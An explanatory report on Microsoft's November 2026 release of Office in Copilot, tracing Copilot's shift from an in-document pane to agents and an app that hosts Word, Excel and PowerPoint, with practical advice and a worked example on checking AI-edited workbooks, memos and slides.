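# Microsoft's Office in Copilot and the pitch of Copilot as the "new OS for work" (November 2026)

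## What Microsoft launched, and when

Microsoft made Office in Copilot generally available on November 17, 2026, at Ignite in San Francisco, its annual conference for corporate customers and their IT staff. The feature puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the app for Copilot, the company's AI assistant, so people can write a report or build a budget there without opening the separate programs. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), a company post published the same day, also announced the general availability of Home, the app's new starting screen.

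In *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, Constantin (2026) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella opened his keynote that day with an apology for an outage the week before, and went on to call Copilot "the new operating system for work". An operating system is the basic software, such as Windows, on which a computer's other programs run. In *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the slogan as a sign that Microsoft intends to turn Copilot from an assistant into the layer on which all knowledge work takes place.

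Microsoft announced the redesigned app on September 25, and Nadella used the phrase "a new OS for work" the same day. He had promised an app of this kind in June. The main change in November was who could get the app.

### The basic terms

Office is Microsoft's family of programs for making documents, chiefly Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft 365 is the subscription that includes them, along with Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, and online storage. Spataro said Microsoft 365 stores more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), with 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion new files arriving every week.

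Copilot is harder to define because Microsoft uses the name for several things: a general assistant that answers questions and drafts text, a pane inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint where the assistant works on the open document, and a separate app. The pane, known as the in-app Copilot, is the older arrangement and is still available. Before the September redesign, Microsoft had already renamed the app that served as the main entry point to Office. According to its support pages, "Microsoft 365 (Office)" became "Microsoft 365 Copilot" on the web, on phones and in Windows. The September app is officially named Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, explains that it replaced the separate Copilot apps for consumers and businesses.

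Copilot runs primarily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Microsoft integrates Word, Excel deeper into Copilot* (2026). Both companies also compete with Microsoft, and both had released their own tools for making documents in the months before the launch.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, instead of only answering questions. If someone wants last quarter's travel costs by department, for example, an agent looks for the expense files, builds the workbook, fills it in and returns it for checking, whereas a chatbot explains how to lay out the table. Microsoft had moved the in-app Copilot in this direction by April 2026. Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint* describes an assistant that takes actions within each program as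 well as answering questions about it.

A tenant is an organization's separate area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users, data and settings. A company with 5,000 employees normally has a single tenant, where its administrators choose which features employees see.

General availability is Microsoft's label for a finished release, as opposed to a preview. Microsoft's release notes for Copilot describe a gradual deployment, in which a feature reaches some users in an organization before the rest. Two colleagues can have different versions of a "generally available" product for a while. Access also depends on licenses. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), an independent check of the conference announcements, warned that the label does not mean all customers get a feature, and that it often covers one part of an announced item while the rest is still in preview.

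Microsoft's Frontier program gives customers early access to Copilot features that are not yet generally available. Employees at companies that have not joined usually have to wait, even for features shown in the keynote. Some features start in a private preview for a smaller number of customers.

### The parts of the app

In September, Microsoft presented the new Copilot as an app with three new capabilities, Home, Code and Autopilot, and described Office in Copilot as something people would find within Home. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces that wording. By November, Spataro was listing Office in Copilot alongside Home, and Nadella covered Workspaces separately in the keynote, which brought the number of names to five.

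- Home is the starting screen, which joins Chat, for questions and short requests, with Cowork, an agent that takes over a whole task and works through it to the end.
- Office in Copilot lets people create, open and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside the app.
- Code builds small applications, such as trackers and dashboards, from a description in plain language.
- Autopilot is a long-running agent with its own identity, memory and workspace, which keeps working while its user is away.
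- Workspaces are spaces that a team shares with its agents and with Copilot.

In the background, Auto picks an AI model and a level of effort for each request, and Work IQ finds relevant company emails, meetings, chats and files. Administrators can use a separate product, Agent 365, to register, permit, monitor and audit their organization's agents.

The five parts differ in price and were at different stages of release when Ignite opened. Only the first two in the list became generally available that day.

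### From June to November 2026

In June 2026, Nadella promised a Copilot "super app" at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, according to *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the news site GeekWire. A super app combines functions that people otherwise get from several apps. That month Microsoft also showed Scout, which it described as its first "always-on" assistant, able to run online even when the user's computer is off. Scout later became Autopilot.

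Microsoft also reorganized the teams that would build the app. Constantin (2026), in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, reported on June 28 that Jacob Andreou, formerly of the social media company Snap, had risen to executive vice president in charge of Copilot after one year at Microsoft. He oversaw 11,000 people and was merging the consumer and business teams. The plan for a single app probably both prompted the merger and depended on it, because one app for both audiences would have been awkward to build with two separate organizations.

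On July 29, on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call, Nadella confirmed that the app would arrive later in the year. The News International's *What to expect from Microsoft's Copilot ‘super app’* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would serve "both consumer and commercial experiences". He said Copilot was moving "from chat to Cowork to Autopilot", that is, from answering, to carrying out a task on request, to working continuously. The app that followed is structured in the same order.

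Microsoft executives first demonstrated the app to corporate customers at an event on Wednesday, September 23. Nadella compared the arrival of such tools to that of the personal computer, when emailed Excel spreadsheets gradually replaced typed memos sent by fax.

Spataro published the public announcement on Microsoft's blog two days later, on Friday, September 25, and Nadella wrote on X that Microsoft was building Copilot as "a new OS for work". In July, Nadella had spoken of consumers and businesses together, but the September launch was aimed more at businesses. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) described a central interface where customers could chat, write code and use Autopilot.

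Microsoft's September announcement already included Office, but the company had not yet released the feature. Andreou told AFP that many companies had put simplified document viewers into their products over the past year, "But this is full-blown Office." Individual Microsoft 365 subscribers and businesses in Microsoft's testing program were to get the feature "in the coming weeks", according to the AFP report in New Vision.

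On September 29, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) gave separate timetables for the other parts. Home would reach the Frontier program in the coming weeks. Today, a command center for mail, calendar and Teams that is now part of Home, was due in private preview in October. Microsoft planned to bring Code to Frontier and Autopilot to private preview at the end of September. Much of what Microsoft announced on September 25 was still to come, and most customers could not yet use it.

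Microsoft introduced Office in Copilot around October 9 in a separate post, *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*. "Today, we're bringing the full power of Office into the Copilot app," it wrote, more than five weeks before general availability. According to the post, a document opens beside the conversation that produced it, colleagues can edit it at the same time, and the file is an ordinary Office file in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. *The new Microsoft Copilot app is getting the full Office experience* (Hale, 2026) brought the news to a wider readership on October 12. If Microsoft kept to the rollout order it had given AFP, some households had Word inside Copilot before most large companies did.

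In its October 30 round-up of Copilot features, Microsoft (2026) said Home was also rolling out in stages, to Frontier customers that month and worldwide in November. It said Autopilot would start to reach Frontier in November.

Microsoft's blogs had already described nearly everything about the Copilot app that Nadella presented on November 17. Office in Copilot became generally available less than eight weeks after it was announced, which is quick for software that has to open spreadsheets made over several decades. Code was still not broadly available on November 17. Microsoft had promised in September that it would be "in the coming weeks", and Spataro repeated that promise on November 17. Office Watch gives December as the due date.

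### What was new in November

The change that affected most people was that Office in Copilot and Home left early access. Companies that had stayed out of the Frontier program, as cautious ones tend to, could now plan to give both to their staff. Microsoft (2026) reported in its November round-up that Office in Copilot had rolled out that month.

Several smaller releases were new at Ignite. Autopilot began to reach Frontier customers on the day of the keynote. Copilot Managed Runtime, a service for hosting and managing apps securely, became generally available before Code did. Microsoft added plugins for sales, service, finance and legal teams. Plugins connect Copilot to particular kinds of work or to other companies' software, and Nadella announced one for Salesforce, the maker of customer-management software. Agent 365 gained tools that show what drives an organization's AI spending.

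Workspaces are a less clear case. Nadella presented them in the keynote as the moment for "a true multiplayer form factor", meaning a Copilot that a group uses together. But Microsoft had already described them in the October round-up, and it calls them the evolution of Copilot Notebooks, an older feature. The November additions were narrower. They let Copilot suggest relevant Workspaces, point out recent changes and unresolved items in them, and remember a team's working preferences. Microsoft released these functions to Frontier that month and planned a worldwide release for December.

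Office Watch tried to measure how much of what Microsoft announced at Ignite had been released. It split the 59 items in Microsoft's official list of Ignite news into 215 features and sorted them by what a customer could use the next day.

| Status on November 18, 2026 | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Generally available | 76 |
| Available at extra cost | 8 |
| In preview or limited to Frontier | 109 |
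| Coming later, with a date | 8 |
| Announced without a date | 14 |

Just over a third of the features were generally available without an extra charge. That share is a poor guide to how complete the Copilot app is, because it covers everything Microsoft showed at Ignite, most of which has nothing to do with Word or Excel. Of the 76 finished features, 51 belong to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and other platforms for developers and data specialists. The share also depends on how finely one divides the announcements into features.

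Office Watch found that Office in Copilot and Home were the parts that had actually arrived for Microsoft 365 users, and that both had "been announced before". Autopilot, Workspaces and Code, which drew much of the attention, still required the Frontier program, an extra license or both. Office Watch advised readers to believe in a Copilot feature when they see it. That is a little too skeptical about Office in Copilot, which had arrived, but it is fair advice for an employee who watched the keynote on Tuesday and opened the app on Wednesday expecting all five parts.

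## From Copilot inside Office to Office inside Copilot

For the three years before Office in Copilot, Microsoft mostly put the assistant inside the Office programs, so people opened a document first and then asked Copilot for help with it. What Copilot could do to a document changed a good deal in that time. By early 2026, Microsoft also offered agents that created documents within the Copilot app. Office in Copilot draws on both the assistant in the Office programs and these agents.

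### The pane beside the document

Large companies could buy the first in-app Copilot from November 2023 as an add-on to Microsoft 365. Users could ask it to draft or rewrite a passage in Word, summarize a long document, suggest a formula in Excel or turn a Word file into slides. In April 2026, Microsoft called the early Copilot "a passive partner in documents". It could answer questions, but it was much worse at changing existing files directly, because the AI models of the time were not good enough to operate the programs. A lawyer could ask what a contract's termination clause meant and get a usable answer, but a request to renumber the clauses and repair the cross-references was likely to go wrong.

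In September 2025 Microsoft added a free Copilot Chat pane to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the note-taking program OneNote. It was for employees whose companies paid for Microsoft 365 but not for the separate Copilot license, which cost $30 per user per month. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Desktop Apps Are Getting a new Copilot Chat Sidebar* describes a pane that could use the open file as context, accept uploads of several other files and generate images. Users opened it from the ribbon, the strip of buttons at the top of each program. Microsoft told administrators that the free pane depended on a setting that pins Copilot Chat for an organization's users.

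The free pane worked from the web and could not access a company's emails, meetings and stored files on its own. Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that users could get around much of this by uploading a work file, or by typing a slash to pick one from a list, and called this added context "practically the great equalizer with the licensed version". That seems right for a job that depends on two or three known files, but it is less convincing when the user does not know which files matter. Reasoning across all of a company's work data still required the license, according to Maginative's *Copilot Now Built Into Microsoft 365 Apps*.

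The Copilot conversation pane shared a window with the document but was still separate from it, and getting its answers into the document took some effort. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) describes one route from Copilot to Word at the time, in which the user first moved the text to a Copilot page, a shared page built on Microsoft's Loop software. Microsoft was about to add an "Open in Word" button.

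Paying customers also noticed the change. When Microsoft unified Copilot Chat across the Office programs that month, it dropped some features in Word and PowerPoint, a few of them only temporarily. Earlier in-app conversations did not carry over to the new pane, but administrators could still retrieve them.

### Agent Mode

Agent Mode, which Microsoft began to release in the fall of 2025, let Copilot edit the open file in several steps, using the program's own features. The 2023 assistant could suggest a formula to a manager who wanted to forecast sales under three growth rates. In Agent Mode, Copilot can add a sheet to the manager's workbook, write the formulas and draw the chart, and the manager checks the result.

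Microsoft introduced Agent Mode in PowerPoint in November 2025, later than in the other two programs and only for Frontier customers. The next round of improvements, called wave 3, brought more of this editing to all three. Windows Report's *Microsoft announces wave 3 of 365 Copilot with agentic AI* describes Excel in the most detail. Copilot could model scenarios, refresh inputs and build tables, formulas and charts directly in the workbook, and users could review and reverse the edits.

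On April 22, 2026, Microsoft made multi-step editing generally available. It became the default for companies with Copilot licenses and for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium, a consumer plan. Personal and Family subscribers could also use it. Users could choose which AI model did the work and which changes went into the document, according to Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features*. Microsoft said it still wanted to improve the quality and correctness of edits in "complex, high-stakes work like finance spreadsheets and legal documents."

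Microsoft also published figures for the month before that release. The number of times each user tried Copilot per week had risen by 52% in Word, 67% in Excel and 11% in PowerPoint, and the thumbs-up rate had risen by 21%, 65% and 25% respectively. Without the starting levels, it is hard to judge from these increases how good the edits were. If the thumbs-up rate is the positive share of all ratings, though, it cannot exceed 100%, so Excel's rate must have been about 61% or lower before it rose by 65%.

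A week before Agent Mode became the default, Microsoft took the free pane away from many of the people who had got it in September. Microsoft's *Updates to Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote* (2026), a March notice to administrators, set April 15 as the date users without a Copilot license would lose Copilot in those four programs. Microsoft said it was reserving the full experience there, with advanced reasoning and a choice of models, for paying users. The notice applied to organizations with more than 2,000 users. Smaller ones got a separate notice, which Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* also covers.

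This was a change of plan. According to an earlier notice in itelio's *New features coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, unlicensed users were to get Agent Mode between January and March 2026, though without access to work data.

### Separate agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

With the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, users started from a conversation in Copilot instead of an open file. Microsoft (2025) announced the agents to administrators on November 18, 2025. It later revised its timetable and scheduled them to roll out in February 2026 to licensed users whose organizations had enabled Anthropic's models.

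A user chose an agent from a menu in Copilot, or typed "@" and selected it, and then described the document. Windows Report's *Microsoft Rolls Out Chat-first Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents* gives "Build a three-slide pitch" as one sample request. The agent asked clarifying questions and produced a draft. The user could keep refining it in conversation or open it in Word, Excel or PowerPoint for detailed editing. Microsoft described the sequence as "from chat-first creation to app-first refinement".

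The agents became more important in April, when large organizations lost the free pane. The blogger kurtsh (2026) pointed out that unlicensed employees could still use the agents, but only within the Copilot app. Chris Menard Training told these users they might have to rely more on that app. For employees without a license, making documents with Copilot had therefore moved from Word to the Copilot app seven months before Ignite.

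In May, Microsoft redesigned both the Copilot app and Copilot inside Office (Microsoft, 2026). In the app, it enlarged the box where people type requests and put tools for the task at hand below it. In the Office programs, it gave Copilot a single entry point, with suggestions for what to do next.

### The retirement of the agents

Microsoft is retiring the three agents between mid-November and the end of December 2026, and Chat has taken over their work. Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), written by a Microsoft 365 systems engineer, explains that licensed users can ask Chat to create or edit a document, workbook or presentation without first selecting an agent.

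Files that the agents produced are unaffected. Users can still read saved conversations but cannot continue them. Someone halfway through refining a report with the Word agent has to start a new conversation in Chat and may have to repeat earlier instructions, such as which figures to leave out or what tone to use.

Administrators can block the agents through Agent 365 before the retirement reaches their organization, but they cannot disable them because Microsoft manages them. Once retired, the agents will no longer appear in the list where users find agents. Topedia Blog describes the replacement only for people with a Copilot license, so it is unclear whether unlicensed users, whom Microsoft had directed to these agents in April, get the same replacement.

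### How far this is a reversal

The three arrangements differ mainly in where a person starts and where that person edits by hand.

| | In-app Copilot | Separate agents | Office in Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual starting point | An open file | A request in the Copilot app | A request or a recent file in the Copilot app |
| Place for editing by hand | Word, Excel or PowerPoint | Word, Excel or PowerPoint, after opening the draft there | The Copilot app, beside the conversation |
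| Result | An Office file | An Office file | An Office file |
| Status in December 2026 | Still offered | Being retired | Generally available |

Office in Copilot can fairly be called a "reversal", because it puts Word's editing tools inside the Copilot app, whereas the Copilot pane is part of Word. The agents already let people start a document from a conversation, and in the fall of 2026 Microsoft added a full editor in the same place.

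The word fits less well for the Copilot app as a whole, because that app is the renamed Office app. Microsoft still describes it as the starting place for finding, creating and sharing files, and people were opening Word documents from it before Copilot was in its name.

Files opened in Copilot are still ordinary Office files, and Microsoft syncs changes to them with the regular Office programs. They keep their formatting, comments, sharing permissions and version history, according to *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*. A colleague who never opens Copilot can work on the same report in Word. Microsoft still offers Word, Excel and PowerPoint as separate programs.

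Recent updates suggest that Microsoft isn't winding down in-app Copilot either. In October, it redesigned the pane in all three programs to match the Copilot app, and added accounting and data-cleaning skills in Excel and a legal plugin in Word. Two weeks before Ignite, it gave the Excel pane links to the sheets, ranges and charts that Copilot has just changed, which people previously had to find themselves. Microsoft probably wouldn't put this much work into the pane if it were about to drop it, though that is evidence only about the next year or so.

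Microsoft now offers Office inside Copilot as well as Copilot inside Office, and it promotes the newer arrangement ahead of the older one. An employee with a Copilot license can still work in Excel as before.

### Microsoft's reason for the change

Microsoft's stated reason is continuity. *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app* promises that people can get from an idea to a finished document "without losing context", and argues that good work rarely comes from a single prompt. A launch brief goes through several hands, and a budget changes as its assumptions do. Spataro made a broader version of the argument at Ignite, where he wrote that asking questions, handing off tasks and building things had each needed a different tool, and "you were the glue holding it all together."

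This is a good argument against the separate agents, whose users had to leave the conversation to edit a draft properly, but a weaker one against the pane, which already kept the conversation and the document in one window. Someone who works in a single spreadsheet all afternoon gains little from opening it in Copilot. The gain is probably larger for work that spans several files, such as a budget, the memo that explains it and the slides for the board, because one conversation can lead to all three.

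Better models probably also contributed to Office's move into the Copilot app, although Microsoft did not give them as a reason. When Copilot could only advise, people had to edit the document themselves, so it made sense to show the advice in a pane. Once Copilot could do much of the editing, it made more sense to start with the request and bring up the document when there was something to check.

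Microsoft's September 2025 redesign of Copilot left old in-app conversations behind, and the current retirement freezes conversations with the agents, but the files survived both changes. For anyone who needs to know later why a document looks the way it does, an explanation in a comment in the file is more likely to survive the next redesign than one in a Copilot conversation.

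## How a document is made and edited in Copilot

The steps for making a document in Copilot are much the same in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but the likely mistakes differ. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can be harder to notice than a clumsy sentence in a memo, because the number it produces may look right.

### Starting a document

Home has one box for requests, with a switch between Chat and Cowork. Chat is enough for a first draft, while a report that draws on five files is better suited to Cowork. According to Spataro, Copilot may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, and it transfers the task if the user agrees. Users can pick an AI model or leave the choice to Auto.

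In *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*, the sample request asks Copilot to turn research notes into a launch brief for customers, with an executive summary, key messages, risks and next steps. This request is a good model because it specifies the source, the reader and the sections. Chat may ask clarifying questions, as the older agents did, but giving the length, audience and source files at the start is usually quicker than correcting a draft based on wrong guesses.

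A team that writes the same kind of document every month can save its instructions as a skill, which Copilot applies when it fits the task. Microsoft extended skills from Cowork to Chat in November, and users can create one by describing it in plain language. A skill for a monthly sales memo might set the order of the headings and require a source for every figure.

People who already have a file can open it from Library, which lists recent work, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from both Copilot and the standalone programs, Copilot pages, and AI-generated images. The file opens beside a Copilot conversation. Users can also create a new document, workbook or presentation from Library and write the first draft themselves.

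Office in Copilot keeps its files in OneDrive, so a workbook saved only on a laptop presumably has to be uploaded there before anyone can edit it in Copilot.

### How Copilot builds the file

Microsoft explained part of the process in 2025, when it introduced the separate agents whose work Chat now does. The agents used the same Word, Excel and PowerPoint skills as Agent Mode. They ran inside what Microsoft called an "agentic harness", software that gives an AI model its tools and takes it through the steps of a job. The agents planned, checked and refined each document in several stages.

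Microsoft also described the agents' reasoning as "code-optimized". This probably means the model writes code to build the file instead of filling in cells and text boxes one at a time. Chat probably works similarly.

Automatic checks of this kind are good at catching mechanical faults, such as a formula that returns an error, but are less likely to catch a mistaken assumption. If Copilot counts refunds as sales, every formula still works but the total is too high, and only someone who knows what the columns mean is likely to notice.

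### Editing by hand and by request

Once the draft is open beside the conversation, users can edit the text, cells or slides with the programs' familiar controls, or ask Copilot to make the changes.

Copilot keeps the conversation history, so follow-up requests can be short. Microsoft's examples are "Make the opening more direct" and a request for a table comparing three rollout options. Correcting a wrong date or a misspelled name by hand is faster than asking Copilot and doesn't risk changing the rest of the page. Copilot is more useful for changes that would take a person several minutes, such as adding that table.

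Broad requests need more care than narrow ones. "Make this shorter" lets Copilot cut anything in the document, including the condition that a price is subject to board approval. "Shorten the second section and keep all the conditions" is easier to check because the user knows where to look.

After a rewrite in Word, the main thing to check is whether the meaning has changed. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (2026) reports that Copilot in Word now cites its sources, which helps with this check. The reader still has to open a source to see whether it supports the sentence. In November, Microsoft added a personnel-document plugin for Word and Cowork that bases its answers on source documents and its drafts on approved templates.

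It's harder to check a file by reading it in Excel than in Word, because a cell that shows $4.2 million may contain a formula or a typed number, and the two look identical on the sheet. If Copilot enters a sales total as a plain number, the total won't update when the underlying sales change. Users can guard against this by asking for formulas and clicking on the important cells to see what they contain.

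PowerPoint users mostly have to worry about layout and branding. Cowork can apply a brand kit, which is a company's stored colors, fonts and writing style, when the user names it in the request. Microsoft released this feature in November for documents and presentations so that people do not have to restyle them afterward. A brand kit does not improve the content, and people may check a polished slide less carefully than a plain one.

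### Reviewing and undoing changes

Copilot saves its own edits, the user's and those of colleagues in a single file. Nobody has to merge drafts, but there is no untouched draft to go back to unless somebody saves a copy. The main safeguard Microsoft describes is version history, OneDrive's record of earlier states of a file.

Version history works well when one person is editing and wants to discard the last half hour of changes. It works less well for a shared document, because restoring the version from 2 p.m. also removes what colleagues added at 2:15. Copying the file before a large request, such as restructuring a contract, is safer.

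The copy also makes the changes easier to review, because desktop Word's Compare command can mark the differences between two documents. Gadget Hacks mentions an AI alternative, Microsoft's Analyst agent, which could compare two versions and pick out the key differences. That is useful for a quick overview, but Compare is the better choice for a contract, since a lawyer needs to see small differences as well as key ones.

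In early November, Microsoft added links to the sheets and ranges that Copilot changes in Excel, which make review quicker. Its release notes list the links for Copilot in Excel on Windows, Mac and the web, so someone planning extensive changes to a workbook may want to work in Excel instead of the Copilot app. The links do not show whether a change was right or whether it affected a formula on another sheet.

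### Working on a file with colleagues

When several people edit a file together, they see who else is in the document and each other's changes in real time.

Sharing a document this way gives colleagues access to the file, but not necessarily to the conversation beside it, where the user may have told Copilot to leave out a region or use a particular exchange rate. Decisions like these belong in the document or in a comment if they affect the figures.

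Broad requests are also riskier when several people are editing at once. If one person asks Copilot to tighten a whole report while another is revising the conclusion, Copilot could rewrite the paragraph the second person is working on. Agreeing on who edits which section avoids most of these conflicts.

### What still requires the standalone programs

Microsoft's November round-up describes "full Word, Excel, and PowerPoint editing" inside Copilot and lists no exceptions. "Full" is hard to take literally, because the standalone programs have different functions on Windows, Mac and the web.

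The editor in Copilot is probably based on Office for the web, the version that runs in a browser. Copilot previously sent users there to finish their drafts, according to Gadget Hacks, and the new editor also depends on files in OneDrive. If so, Office in Copilot has the same limitations. Office for the web has long been unable to run Excel macros written in VBA, the programming language built into desktop Office, and does not support some older add-ins that companies install on Windows.

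| Function | Office in Copilot | Standalone programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a file from a request | Yes | Yes, with in-app Copilot |
| Editing by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Comments, sharing and simultaneous editing | Yes | Yes |
| Version history | Yes | Yes, for files in OneDrive |
| Links to Copilot's changes in a workbook | Unclear | Yes, in Excel |
| Source citations from Copilot in a document | Unclear | Yes, in Word |
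| Running VBA macros | Probably not | Yes, on Windows and Mac |
| Working without an internet connection | Probably not | Yes, on Windows and Mac |

A finance department whose month-end workbook depends on macros should therefore keep using desktop Excel for it. Anyone who edits on flights or uses a specialist add-in, such as a reference manager in Word, should also keep using the desktop apps for that work. For an ordinary memo, budget or presentation, the missing functions may never matter.

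Microsoft lists the Copilot app for the web, Windows, iPhone, iPad and Android, but not for Mac. The browser is therefore the safest choice for Mac users who want to edit a document beside a Copilot conversation. They can also use Copilot inside the Mac versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Phones are better suited to starting and reading documents than to editing them. Before launching Office in Copilot, Microsoft updated the iPhone and iPad app to let people create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by describing them or supplying text from other files. They could then preview a file, ask questions about it and get a summary. On Android, an update that Microsoft planned for winter 2025–26 let people open Office files in Copilot and ask about them, but sent them to the separate Word, Excel or PowerPoint app to edit. Newer versions may allow more, but it makes sense to keep the separate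 apps installed until the editing controls appear in Copilot on a particular phone.

### An illustration: from a sales workbook to a memo and slides

Suppose a sales manager has a workbook with 1,240 orders from the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. She needs a two-page memo for the sales director and five slides for a meeting.

She opens the workbook from Library and asks Copilot to add a summary sheet, with formulas, showing revenue by region for each quarter and the growth between them. What comes back is the same workbook with a new sheet. If everything is right, the sheet contains these figures:

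| Region | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | $1.50 million | $1.80 million | 20.0% |
| South | $1.40 million | $1.40 million | 0.0% |
| West | $0.85 million | $1.00 million | 17.6% |
| Total | $3.75 million | $4.20 million | 12.0% |

She first checks whether the formulas cover all the orders. A formula that stops at row 1,000 leaves out 241 orders and gives no error message. She can select the whole revenue column in the original data and compare the sum Excel shows at the bottom of the window with the $7.95 million the two quarters should total.

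The growth rate for the whole company should come from the two totals, $3.75 million and $4.20 million, which gives 12.0%. If Copilot averages the three regional rates instead, it gets 12.5%. The error would be hard to spot by eye, and a wrong rate in the workbook would carry over to the memo and the slides.

She gives Copilot the checked workbook and asks it to write the sales director a two-page memo that uses only figures from the summary sheet. Copilot creates a new Word document. She compares every number in it with the workbook, including those in the text, and checks that the table fits on one page.

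She also looks for explanations the workbook cannot support. The orders show that the North region grew by 20%, but not why. If the memo attributes the growth to a new product or a better sales team, she has to confirm the explanation from another source or delete the sentence.

Then she discovers that someone entered a $150,000 order from the North region twice in 2026. She deletes the duplicate, and the workbook's formulas recalculate. Revenue in the North falls to $1.65 million and its growth to 10.0%. Total revenue falls to $4.05 million, and its growth drops from 12.0% to 8.0%.

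The memo still has the old 12% figure, because a figure in a Word sentence is normally plain text with no link to the workbook. She asks Copilot to update the memo from the corrected sheet, then rereads the whole memo. Searching for "12%" would find the old figure but miss the phrase "double-digit growth", which is now also wrong.

She asks for the slides in Cowork, giving Copilot the corrected memo and the workbook and naming the company's brand kit. Copilot takes the argument from the memo and the chart data from the workbook, so that an error in the memo does not spread to the charts. It produces a PowerPoint presentation, which she checks for wrong fonts, text that runs off a slide, and charts that still show the old numbers.

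The scale of each chart matters too. If a bar chart of total revenue starts at $3.5 million instead of zero, the bar for 2026 is more than twice as tall as the one for 2025, even though revenue rose only 8%. She also makes sure the slides still mention the flat sales in the South, because bad news like this is easy to lose when two pages of text become five slides.

Copilot would probably save this manager a lot of time on typing and formatting, but less on checking. Some checks, such as whether an order is a duplicate, depend on knowledge that may not be in any of the files.

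### Hands-on tests and known faults

Independent hands-on tests of Office in Copilot appear scarce so far. Office Watch's check of the Ignite announcements did not test how the editor handles a long contract or a large workbook.

The most relevant evidence of weakness is that Microsoft said in April it still wanted to improve edits to finance spreadsheets and legal documents. Office in Copilot may have become better at these since then, but users should be most careful with these two kinds of work.

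Companies can learn a lot from a short test, ideally on a copy of a difficult real file, such as a report with cross-references and a custom template or a workbook with several linked sheets. An employee opens the copy in Copilot, asks for one small change, and then opens the result in the standalone program to see whether anything else has moved or disappeared. For a workbook, the employee also compares the totals before and after the change.

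The test is worth repeating after major updates, because a result from the launch month may no longer hold by spring. Office Watch warned in October that some of Microsoft's September changes to Copilot would "hit your screen without warning".

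## How Copilot routes a request and finds company data

Suppose an account manager uses the box in Home to ask for a two-page brief for Thursday's renewal meeting with a customer called Halden, covering the discount the company offered and any open complaints. Auto picks the model and effort, and Work IQ finds the material on Halden. A mistake by either can spoil the brief, even if it reads well.

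### From Chat to Cowork

The account manager starts in Chat. Copilot shows a card recommending that she move to Cowork, and if she accepts, Copilot carries over her request and the relevant parts of the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Home* (2026). These recommendations became generally available on November 17. Home also keeps Chat and Cowork conversations in one history.

According to Microsoft's Ignite announcements, the user has to agree to the move to Cowork. The product page is less clear, because it describes Auto as picking the "mode" as well as the models and effort, which makes the move sound automatic. The user's agreement matters partly because the subscription covers Chat, while Microsoft bills Cowork by usage.

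Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, so it keeps working when her laptop is off. Microsoft promises "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation", but she should still check the brief before Thursday.

Some employees will not have this choice. Cowork was "off by default" when it became generally available in June, and administrators decide who gets it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026). At a company that has left it off, Home presumably offers only Chat.

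### How Auto chooses

Spataro wrote that Auto balances "quality, speed, and cost", without saying how much weight it gives each. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), Auto in Cowork uses a model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 to set the effort at every step, so quick lookups stay fast and harder steps get more reasoning.

Auto can also split a complex task among subagents that work at the same time, each with a model suited to its part. For the Halden brief, one might go through the complaints while another reads the contract. Cowork then combines the results. When Ignite opened, only Frontier customers could get the subagents and the automatic effort setting.

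A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a customer complains of being charged twice for a subscription, and the model has to choose between billing, technical support and account management. Developers pay about four cents per million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, so even hundreds of such decisions cost little. The model also outputs a confidence level, which developers can use to send doubtful cases for review. It is unclear whether Auto uses confidence this way in Copilot.

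GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, has published more about Auto in GitHub Copilot. *Getting more from each token* describes a system that chooses a model based on the kind of work and each model's current state, including its availability, speed, error rate and cost. The same request could therefore go to different models at different times. Auto in the Copilot app may work similarly, but it is part of a different product.

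Cost also gives Microsoft different incentives in Chat and Cowork. *Building the system for AI at work* (Spataro, 2026) describes a subscription whose price stays flat however much people use it. Microsoft therefore has a reason to send Chat requests to cheaper models, whereas in Cowork the customer pays for extra effort. This doesn't mean that Auto chooses badly, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a comparison of Auto's answers with those of the strongest available model, which would help customers judge.

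### Choosing a model by hand

Users can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if their organization allows it. When Cowork became generally available in June, it ran on Anthropic models, and only Frontier customers could use an OpenAI model. In the week before Ignite, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

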